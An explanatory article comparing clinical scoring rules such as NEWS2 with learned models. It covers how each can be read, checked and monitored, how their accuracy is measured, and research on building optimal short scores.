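# Simple Clinical Scoring Rules and Learned Models as Objects of Oversight

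## What scoring rules and learned models are, and how each can be overseen

A clinical scoring rule is a short published formula for judging how ill a patient is. A doctor or nurse gives points for a few findings, such as a fast pulse or an earlier stroke, adds up the points and compares the total with a threshold. Such formulas are about a century old. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on building them by computer, traces them to Ernest Burgess's work in criminal justice, which gave offenders between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and background to predict who would do well on parole. In hospitals, the most common kind is the early warning score, which combines vital signs to identify patients who are getting worse. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) estimate that it is used hundreds of millions of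 times a year, probably more than any other type of clinical prediction model.

Learned models now do some of the same work as scoring rules. An algorithm fits both the form of the calculation and its weights to the records of past patients, and the resulting model is too large to work out by hand. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is used mainly for images, signals and text. Scoring rules are still being introduced. In November 2026 NHS England, which leads the country's public health service, announced that emergency departments would start using a points score for children that winter, as Kirby reported in *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children* (2026).

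Scoring rules and learned models can both send a doctor to the wrong patient, or fail to send one when needed. Someone has to supervise them, and what that person can inspect or correct depends a good deal on how the tool works.

### NEWS2, worked for one patient

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a good example of a scoring rule. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, launched it in 2012 and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. NHS England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022). The whole formula fits in a small table, based on the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

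| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 2 (%) | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 86–87, or 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85, or 95–96 on oxygen | ≤83, or ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
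| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

Each patient is scored on one of the two saturation scales. Scale 2 is for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure (their lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide) whose doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%. Scale 1 is for everyone else. Totals run from 0 to 20.

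For example, a patient has a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% (1) on room air (0), a systolic pressure of 104 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), and is alert (0). The patient's total score is 7.

For a total of 7 or more, the Royal College of Physicians recommends emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, continuous monitoring and usually a move to a higher-dependency area. A total of 5 or 6 calls for urgent review, normally by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse, and at least hourly observations. A total of 1 to 4 calls for a nurse's assessment and observations every four to six hours. None of this patient's readings is extreme enough to score 3, so a rule that reacted only to single extreme values would miss this patient. A patient can reach a total of 12 without any extreme reading.

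The fever also raises the possibility of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Suspected sepsis* (2025), from England's guideline body NICE, uses the same boundary and treats a NEWS2 total of 7 or more as high risk. For lower totals, the guideline allows a clinician with further cause for concern to raise the risk level above the score's. The College also states plainly that worry about a patient overrides a low total. The score is therefore designed to set a minimum response, which clinicians can exceed on their own judgement.

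### Where the points come from

Expert agreement is the oldest source of scoring rules. For NEWS, a College working group compared the weightings of 33 warning scores already in use and made adjustments based on its members' clinical opinion. Gerry and colleagues therefore class NEWS as a product of clinical consensus. But the group also had an analysis of a large hospital database when it chose the weights, and before the launch it tested the finished score on nearly 200,000 sets of observations from about 35,000 admissions.

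CHADS₂, a stroke risk score, also came from a panel of experts. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% for a total of 0 to 18.2% for a total of 6 (Ustun and Rudin, 2016, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*). NEWS2 has no such table. Its total ranks patients and triggers a response, but doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

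The other traditional route starts from logistic regression, a statistical method that chooses a weight for each finding to best fit past patients' outcomes. The developers then round the weights to whole numbers. For SAPS II, an intensive care score from 1993, they multiplied each weight by 10 and took the nearest integer. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 3 points, though the regression had put them well apart. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015), an earlier paper by Ustun and Rudin, states that rounding is known to give worse answers than a direct search for the best whole numbers. Rounding can also push the predicted risks away from the true ones in ways that are hard to correct afterwards.

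A direct search is difficult because the number of possible combinations of small integers grows very quickly with the number of findings. Ustun and Rudin built an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that can do this search for many practical problems and returns a certificate that no other score under the same restrictions fits the data better. If a certified score performs badly, a supervisor can rule out rounding as the cause, which leaves the data or too strict a limit on the score's length. With a hand-rounded score, the supervisor can't tell whether the rounding or the limit is at fault. Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score for seizures in intensive care.

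*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses language models to propose candidate rules in a restricted clinical vocabulary, and ordinary statistical code to accept or reject each proposal based on patient data. The output is a checklist in which every item counts for one point. One example, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, has four items: a fall of at least 15% in a measure of lung function from its five-year best, a current value at or below 50% of the predicted one, a current value at or below 30%, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. A score of two or more means high risk. In external validation on two tasks, using patients from outside the development data, such checklists ranked patients better than the established guideline scores did.

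Scoring rules are often "data-driven" too. Of 34 articles that Gerry and colleagues found on the development of new warning scores, 29 used statistical methods on patient data, three relied on consensus and two modified an existing score. The differences that matter for oversight are how large a tool is and how easily a person can read it. A seven-line score is a scoring rule whether a committee or an algorithm chose its points, and a person can take in all of it at once. Some tools fall between scoring rules and learned models. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues point out that a formula with terms such as 0.41 × age is understandable on paper but useless at the bedside without a calculator.

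### The same patient in a learned model

Logistic regression without the rounding is the nearest relative of the scoring rule. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the products to a constant to get a sum *s*, and turns the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For the patient above, *s* would contain one term for the pulse of 112, another for the temperature of 38.4, and so on. A pulse of 130 would give a different risk from a pulse of 112, whereas NEWS2 gives 2 points for both. Unlike the NEWS2 table, the plain version assumes that *s* changes in a straight line with each measurement. If a high temperature raises *s*, a low one must reduce it, although both are dangerous. The analyst has to correct this by adding bands or curves by hand. With seven readings the whole model is eight numbers that anyone can read, but with several hundred inputs the same formula becomes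 a learned model in the sense used above.

A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests (pulse above 105? if so, temperature above 38?) that ends in a small positive or negative number. The training algorithm adds trees one at a time, often hundreds of them, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. For our patient, the computer runs the seven readings through every tree, adds up the resulting numbers, and converts the sum to a risk, typically with the same logistic formula. The advantage is that one reading can change how much another counts. A pulse of 112 may add less in a patient with a fever than in one without, while in NEWS2 it adds 2 points regardless of the other readings. Each step is as simple as a line of the NEWS2 table, but there are too many steps for anyone to hold in mind.

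A deep network passes the readings through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple curve to it, and the last layer gives the risk. There may be millions of weights, and no single weight has a clinical meaning that a doctor could check. Such a network would have little scope if its only input were seven numbers. Its attraction is that it can also take the heart tracing itself, a chest X-ray, the nurses' notes, or every reading since admission. NEWS2 leaves out much of this information even when it is on the chart. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* notes that NEWS2 distinguishes only between air and extra oxygen, though the percentage of oxygen a patient breathes improves prediction, and that it does not take into account whether the readings are rising or falling.

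All three models would return only a probability for this patient, such as 6% or 11%. A hospital would still have to choose how high the risk must be before someone goes to the bedside.

### How to measure accuracy

Once a tool has an alert threshold, every patient falls into one of four groups: true positives (an alert and deterioration), false positives (an alert but no deterioration), false negatives (no alert but deterioration) and true negatives (no alert and no deterioration). Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who get an alert. Specificity is the share of the other patients who don't. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by deterioration.

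Pankhurst and colleagues measured how well NEWS2 predicted deterioration in about 100,000 admissions to a large hospital in Birmingham. They took the first score of each patient's day and checked whether death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care followed within 24 hours. At a threshold of 5, the sensitivity was 0.46 and the positive predictive value was about 2%, meaning staff would have had to evaluate 52 patients to find one who deteriorated. Deterioration was rare, at 0.22 per 100 patient-days. These rates imply that 10,000 patient-days would include 22 bad outcomes, and that the score would catch about 10 of them and raise some 515 false alarms. The specificity is then roughly 95%, but false alarms still far outnumber correct alerts because so few patients deteriorate. Specificity alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work a tool will create when the outcome is this rare.

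Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, took the highest original NEWS total from each of 1.5 million stays at 28 American hospitals. A threshold of 6 caught 87–89% of the patients who died in hospital and flagged more than a third of all patients. A threshold of 8 caught 72–74% of those who died and flagged only 16% of all patients.

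AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties normally counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the American study, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.87 in California and 0.86 in Illinois for death in hospital. AUROC depends on the outcome and the patients as well as the tool. For death or transfer to intensive care among patients without suspected infection, the values for NEWS were only 0.65 and 0.62. In Birmingham the AUROC was 0.85 when the researchers counted every score and 0.78 when they counted only the first of each day, because the sickest patients have their signs taken most often and are also the easiest to classify. Anyone who compares two tools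 on AUROC needs to know that both were tested on the same outcome and patients, with scores counted the same way.

AUROC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks patients. If a model doubled every risk it reported, its AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who relied on the numbers would be badly misled. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 1,000 patients whom a model puts at 4%, about 40 should have the outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore pairs error rates with scores that have a fixed threshold, and AUROC and calibration with scores that give a risk. Calibration does not apply to a NEWS2 total until somebody attaches a risk to it. A sepsis study of 2,003 patients in Scottish emergency departments provides some risks for NEWS: 5.5% of those with a first total of 0–4 died within 30 days, 13.3% of those with 7 or 8, and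 27.6% of those with 9 or more. Gerry and colleagues found that only 13 of 84 validations of warning scores assessed calibration.

None of these measures settles whether a tool is worth using, since none weighs a missed case against a wasted visit. Net benefit does so:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which one would act. The weight on false positives is p/(1 − p). A doctor who is just willing to act at a risk of 5% accepts 19 needless actions for each useful one, so each false positive counts 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, as much as a true positive. If a tool used on 10,000 patients gives 60 true positives and 380 false positives, the false positives offset 380/19 = 20 of the true ones, and the net benefit is 40 per 10,000. A tool that found 40 cases with no false positives would have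 the same net benefit. A tool with 70 true and 760 false positives would find more cases but have a lower net benefit, 30 per 10,000.

Giving no alerts has a net benefit of zero, and a tool does better than that only if its positive predictive value is higher than p. In the Birmingham data, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 has a net benefit of about −17 per 10,000 patient-days for someone who would act only at a risk of 5%, which is worse than using no score. For someone who would review a patient at a risk of 1%, it is about +5. Acting at 1% may well be sensible, because a bedside review is a small burden compared with the harm of a missed deterioration, but a hospital that adopts the NEWS2 threshold has made that choice whether it meant to or not. The figures also come from one hospital and a restricted group of patients. The researchers excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation, who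 accounted for 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care.

### Three levels of oversight

A supervisor can oversee a scoring rule or a learned model by reading its formula, checking a single output, or monitoring its results over many patients. The two kinds of tool differ most when the supervisor reads the formula and least when the supervisor monitors results.

Reading a scoring rule's formula can expose a fault before it harms anyone and show where to fix it. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale because of such a fault. The original score gave 3 points to a patient with hypercapnic respiratory failure whose oxygen saturation was 90%, even though doctors were aiming for that level. Giving more oxygen would lower the score, but it can harm such patients. Users raised the concern, which anyone could confirm from the chart, and the College added Scale 2, on which a saturation of 90% scores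 0. The same revision gave 3 points to new confusion, which the old chart had left out. Nobody can check a deep network line by line in this way. Reviewers can still read the list of inputs, the outcome that the developers trained it to predict, and a description of the patients in the training data. This material is useful but often brief. Reading a scoring rule has limits too. The chart shows that extra oxygen adds 2 points, but checking whether 2 is the right number requires data.

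Checking a single output means asking whether the tool is right about a particular patient. Part of the check is the same for any tool, because a slipped finger probe or a mistyped pulse will spoil both a NEWS2 total and a network's prediction. With NEWS2, a nurse can also redo the sum in under a minute and see what drives it and what would change it. In the worked case, a temperature of 38.0 instead of 38.4 would lower the total to 6, out of the emergency band, because the score jumps at cut-offs. *FasterRisk* counts this among the practical merits of point scores, since both the arithmetic and the effect of changing an input are easy to check without a calculator. With a learned model, the user can run the patient again with a different temperature and see how the risk changes, but not why. No one can verify a probability from one case with either kind of tool. If a model gives a risk of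 8% and the patient recovers, the prediction may have been right or badly wrong.

Monitoring results over many patients fills that gap without requiring anyone to see how the tool works inside. A hospital records each output and what happened next, then computes the measures described above in the same way for a points score and a deep network. Evidence of this sort, which reading the chart could not have provided, led the College to downgrade one of its own triggers. In the first version of NEWS, a score of 3 on any single measurement counted as heavily as a total of 5. An analysis of a large patient dataset then showed that acting on single 3s would add 40% to the workload and only 3% to the adverse outcomes detected.

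Checking a tool against patient outcomes is difficult for two practical reasons. The first is that bad outcomes are rare, so evidence builds up slowly. The Birmingham researchers had 715 in nine months at a hospital with 1,269 beds, but a small hospital could take years to notice that a tool had got worse. The second is that successful treatment can make a correct alert look wrong. If an alert brings a team and the team saves the patient, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. The College's working group saw this problem when it tried to decide how to validate a warning score. Pankhurst and colleagues largely avoided it by luck, because their hospital was recording NEWS2 while its alerts still ran on an older score.

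### Opacity from complexity and opacity from secrecy

People may call a tool a black box because it is too complex for anyone to follow, even with every weight available, or because its owner keeps a simple formula as a trade secret. The College placed no copyright restriction on NEWS2 and lets anyone download the charts. A company could instead sell a score of the same length and show customers only the total, leaving a ward nurse as unable to see how the seven-line sum worked as if it were a neural network. A university can publish a deep network in full, but this gives everyone access to the network without making it understandable.

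Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A buyer can require disclosure by contract, and a regulator can order it. If the tool is a short score, disclosure allows all the oversight that NEWS2 allows. Disclosure helps less with a complex model, but it lets outsiders run the model on their own patients and look for failures without the owner's permission. Complexity can be addressed only by using a simpler model or by researching what happens inside the large one. An owner who withholds the formula may also withhold validation results. A hospital can then monitor the tool only on its own patients, and only after starting to use it.

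Careless reporting can have much the same effect as secrecy. Gerry and colleagues reviewed how warning scores were developed and found that only nine of the scores were published in enough detail for a reader to calculate an individual patient's risk.

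## The case for simple rules

The case for simple rules grew out of criticism of unaided judgement. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by weighing facts about a person in their heads with predictions that a fixed formula made from the same facts. About 20 studies had tested the two methods against each other by then, and they strongly favoured the formula. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, Meehl made this comparison central to applied psychology and defended it against many objections. By 1996 there was a meta-analysis of 136 studies, and in a preface written that year, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share that favoured the clinician at no more than 5%. The meta-analysis, by Grove and colleagues (2000), also found many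 ties, so the safer conclusion is that formulas rarely do worse than clinicians, not that they always do better.

These studies gave the clinician and the formula the same recorded facts. On a ward, a nurse may also notice that a patient looks grey or has stopped eating, and the studies do not show that a formula does better than a nurse who has that extra information. Their results also support formulas of every kind, including deep networks as well as seven-line scores, so the case for simple formulas needs a further argument, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes supplied in 1979.

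### Why equal weights do nearly as well as fitted ones

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes calls a linear formula proper if its weights were chosen to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and improper if they came from anywhere else, such as intuition or a decision to count every variable equally. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan fixed only whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction, drew 10,000 sets of weights and averaged the results.

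| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 psychiatric patients, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, from 10 variables | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students, from 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

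Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than fitted weights for both groups of students. This is partly because different weights produce much the same ranking. Someone who is high on most of the variables gets a high total under any set of positive weights. Dawes gives an example in which X and Y are unrelated, but the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as medical findings often do, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

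The exact weights can matter very little. Suppose three findings correlate with an outcome at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and with one another at 0.2. The best possible weights count the strongest finding nearly four times as heavily as the weakest, and the weighted total correlates with the outcome at 0.47. With equal weights, the correlation is 0.44. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how accuracy hardly changes near the best weights.

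The other reason is that fitted weights partly reflect chance. An analyst estimates them from a sample, and some of the pattern in a small sample is luck that will not recur. Dawes puts the break-even point at about 15 to 20 cases per variable. The study of grades had nine students per variable, and equal weights predicted better. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per variable, and fitted weights predicted much better, 0.46 to 0.34, which shows that the maximum is not flat everywhere. A modern hospital database, with hundreds of thousands of admissions, is far beyond the break-even point. Dawes's results are therefore a good argument for crude weights when data are scarce, but a weaker one today.

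All this assumes that somebody has chosen the right variables and arranged them so that a higher value always points the same way. Dawes thinks experts do this well but are bad at combining the variables. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. NEWS2 divides the labour similarly. Its bands turn each reading into points that only rise with danger, and adding the points is then enough.

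### Trees and checklists

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and his colleagues developed even simpler rules that require no addition, called fast-and-frugal trees. Each tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. Green and Mehr (1997) built one for patients with suspected heart attacks at a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending about 90% of them to the coronary care unit. Under the tree, patients with a particular change in the ST segment of their heart tracing go to the unit at once. Patients without that change go to an ordinary bed if their main complaint is not chest pain. If it is chest pain, they go to the unit only if they have at least one other warning sign from a short list. In a small sample, the tree identified more of the true heart attacks than the doctors had and sent fewer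 of the other patients to the unit.

Gigerenzer's school explains such results much as Dawes does, arguing that when data are limited, a rule that leaves out information also leaves out noise. The tree appeals to a supervisor because each decision can be traced to the one question at which the patient left the tree. But later questions cannot make up for a wrong answer near the top. In a points score, a misread heart tracing would lose the patient some points, but other findings might still bring the total over the threshold.

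The Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues published in 1992, are probably the best-tested rules of this kind. Doctors use them to decide which injured ankles need an X-ray. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs one only if pressing on the back edge or tip of either bone hurts, or if the patient could not take four steps either just after the injury or in the emergency department. A similar test covers the middle of the foot. Bachmann and colleagues (2003) pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients and found a sensitivity of almost 100%. Where 15% of patients have a fracture, a patient the rules clear has less than a 1.4% chance of having one. The reviewers estimated that the rules would cut unnecessary X-rays by 30–40%. When Stiell's group introduced the rules at one hospital, ankle X-rays fell by 28% there and rose by 2% at a comparison hospital.

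The rules have modest specificity, so many people without a fracture still get an X-ray. This matters little, since the alternative was to X-ray nearly everyone. The task also suits a simple rule unusually well because the aim is only to rule out a fracture, a few physical signs provide most of the information, and an X-ray soon shows whether the judgment was correct. The rules determine who needs an X-ray, but a doctor or a learned model still has to read it.

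### Rudin's argument against black boxes

Dawes compared formulas with people. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed RiskSLIM, makes the best-known argument for preferring simple models to complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a fully black-box model. She suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

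Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that people in the field can use or check it. Scoring rules qualify, but so does one of her examples, a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of stored examples. That network is far too large to work by hand, so a hospital can agree with Rudin without having to use a simple scoring rule. Her argument has four premises, and each is open to a different objection.

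### Many models fit structured data about equally well

Structured data are tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, pulse or number of earlier admissions. Rudin writes that on such data there is often no significant difference in performance between deep networks or boosted trees and much simpler models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but an interpretable model did just as well.

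This situation is called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why this set tends to be large in fields such as healthcare. Two patients with identical readings may have different outcomes, and no model can predict the part that is due to chance. This noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. An analyst who checks for this then moves to a simpler family of models, where a larger fraction of the models comes close to the best.

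Rudin herself limits the premise to structured data and grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. A single pixel of a chest X-ray or point on a heart tracing means nothing by itself. Even for tables, a large Rashomon set is common but not guaranteed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which argues on Rudin's side, notes that cases where the set is extremely small are easy to construct. Only comparisons on hospital records can settle how often such cases occur in medicine.

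### Some of those models are probably simple

Rudin reasons that if many models are nearly as good as the best, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes this argument by treating every possible model as a point in space, with similar models close together. The models that are nearly as good as the best form the Rashomon set, and a large Rashomon set has room for several separate balls of models. If simple models are spread densely enough that every ball contains one, the set holds at least as many simple, accurate models as it has balls. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states the two conditions as enough noise to make the set large and simple functions that can approximate complex ones sufficiently well.

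The proof applies only where its second condition holds, and nobody can check that from a particular hospital's data. "Simple" in the proof means something like a polynomial of lower degree, which may still be far too long for a ward chart. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), who also favour interpretable models, concede in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that scores simple enough to compute by hand may lack accuracy on complex data. They put their hopes in larger models with a readable structure.

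The models in a large Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual patients. Rudin sees this as freedom for experts to choose the model they find most sensible. But it also means that whether an alert goes off for a patient may depend on which of several equally accurate scores the hospital happened to pick.

### An added explanation can misstate the model

Developers often answer complaints about black boxes by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates the first and serves as its explanation. Rudin objects partly on logical grounds. A perfectly faithful explanation could replace the original, so nobody would need the black box, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one output in ten, and the user cannot tell which one.

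An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produced them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may use only those. For image models, a common explanation is a map of the areas that most influenced the output. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

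*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives another reason why imitating a black box with a simple model is harder than predicting real outcomes with one. Real outcomes are noisy, so a simple model can predict them as well as a complex one. But a trained black box's outputs contain no such noise, so a simple model that imitates them has to reproduce every detail of how they vary or lose accuracy.

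This premise counts against relying on explanations as a safeguard, but it does not count against a hospital that ignores them and judges a black box by its record with patients, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism they do not understand. Even a rough explanation can also expose a serious fault. Rudin acknowledges this in discussing a network for chest X-rays whose output depended on the word "portable" printed on the image. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have brought the problem to light.

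### Errors are easier to find in a legible model

Rudin's practical case rests mostly on COMPAS. The score takes more than 130 inputs, which staff enter by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of completed forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 7% for a score with seven inputs, such as NEWS2. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is left out. If the formula were published, they could see the omission and allow for it. She compares COMPAS with a model that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the county's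 data are similar to those of COMPAS.

The example is mainly evidence against secrecy and long forms. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A learned model that takes its inputs directly from the electronic record avoids typing errors of this kind, though it inherits any already in the record. The premise also depends on readers actually finding the errors they could find. Experiments are needed to test whether clinicians catch more errors when they can read the model.

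### How a computer finds the best short score

If a good short score exists, someone still has to find it. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped with the job. The algorithm replaces this tinkering with one explicit goal. It looks for the points that make the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + λ × k

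Here the sum runs over all n past patients. For each patient, s is the total score, including a constant, and y is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. The number of findings that get any points is k, and each finding's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10. A patient with a total of 2 who had the outcome adds 0.13 to the sum, and one who did not adds 2.13, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each finding that gets points. If λ is 0.01, adding a finding is worthwhile only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.01.

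With ten candidate findings, there are already about 17 trillion possible scores. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all. The loss is shaped like a smooth bowl, and the algorithm approximates it from below with flat planes, finds the best whole-number score for the planes, and adds another plane wherever the fit is poor. Because the planes never rise above the bowl, they give a lower limit on the loss of any score. When the loss of an actual score equals that limit, RiskSLIM can certify the score as optimal. The proof may take too long to complete. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) allowed exact methods of this kind ten minutes per problem, and on several data sets the methods ran out of time before completing a proof.

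*FasterRisk* gives up the proof of optimality to run faster. It first finds a pool of short formulas with decimal weights, then multiplies each formula's weights by a range of factors before rounding, which reduces the accuracy lost to rounding. The user can choose among scores with nearly equal accuracy, which are in effect a sample from the Rashomon set.

AutoScore, another popular program, ranks the variables, adds them one by one until accuracy stops improving much, and converts regression weights into points, rather than minimising the formula above. Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores*, improved the ranking step, using data on 388,576 emergency admissions in Singapore to predict death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The usual ranking, which comes from a random forest (a model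 that averages many decision trees), placed metastatic cancer only 16th of 41 variables, although adding it made the score clearly better. Ning and colleagues instead averaged each variable's importance over 350 regression models that were all nearly as good as the best one. The resulting six-variable score had an AUROC of 0.756, about level with a 16-variable score and with a random forest that used the same 16 variables (0.754). The standard readmission score, LACE, reached 0.733. Ning and colleagues built their score as an illustration and warn against using it on patients without further validation.

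### A seizure score in use

The RiskSLIM seizure score from Massachusetts General Hospital is called 2HELPS2B, a memory aid for its six items. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built it from 5,427 recordings of brain activity (EEG) to estimate which hospital patients would have a seizure during monitoring. Many seizures in very ill patients have no outward sign, and continuous EEG is expensive.

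| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 Hz (2H) | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges (E) | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both (L) | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern (P) | 1 |
| An earlier seizure (S) | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges (2B) | 2 |

A total of 0 means a 5% risk of seizure, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50% and 4 means 73%. The AUROC was 0.82. A doctor can memorise the whole tool, and a supervisor can dispute any line of it.

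However, five of the six items are features that a trained specialist has to identify in the tracing. The score combines the items, which Dawes thought people do badly, but still relies on people to identify them, which he thought they do well. A hospital without a specialist on duty at night cannot use the score then, however simple the addition. A deep network that takes the raw tracing as its input would not have that limitation.

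### Optimising for decisions instead of fit

RiskSLIM's loss counts errors at every level of risk, including levels where an error would not change anyone's decision. Chi and Birbil instead choose whole-number points that maximise the average net benefit over a list of action thresholds, minus a penalty for each variable. They also prove that a score with high net benefit across the thresholds must rank patients well, though good ranking does not guarantee high net benefit.

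In practice the change of goal made little difference. On eight public data sets, four of them medical, the new scores did not differ significantly from RiskSLIM, ordinary regression or XGBoost (a widely used boosted-tree program) in AUROC or net benefit. They were better calibrated than XGBoost and used fewer variables than ordinary regression. On the heart disease data, which covered only 303 patients, the method's summary measure of net benefit fell from 0.36 on the training patients to 0.21 on new ones, compared with 0.28 for XGBoost. The detailed case study concerns loans, and no one has yet validated the method on outside patients. The thresholds in the experiments were 10 percentage points apart, so a hospital that sends a nurse at a risk of 1% or 5% would have to supply much more closely spaced ones.

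### The Johns Hopkins falls study

In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hospital can gain by improving its existing scoring rule. Nurses at Johns Hopkins score each patient's risk of falling on 18 items, with cut-offs at 6 and 13 points. The researchers kept the form and the cut-offs but used an algorithm to choose new weights from past admissions to three hospitals. They required that no item have negative points and that a worse level of a problem never score less than a milder one. The existing score had an AUROC of 0.86. The new weights and some extra items from the record raised it to 0.91, and XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same information. The constrained score therefore achieved most of XGBoost's improvement without being a black box. When the researchers changed their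 definition of high risk, its weights also changed less than the importance of XGBoost's variables.

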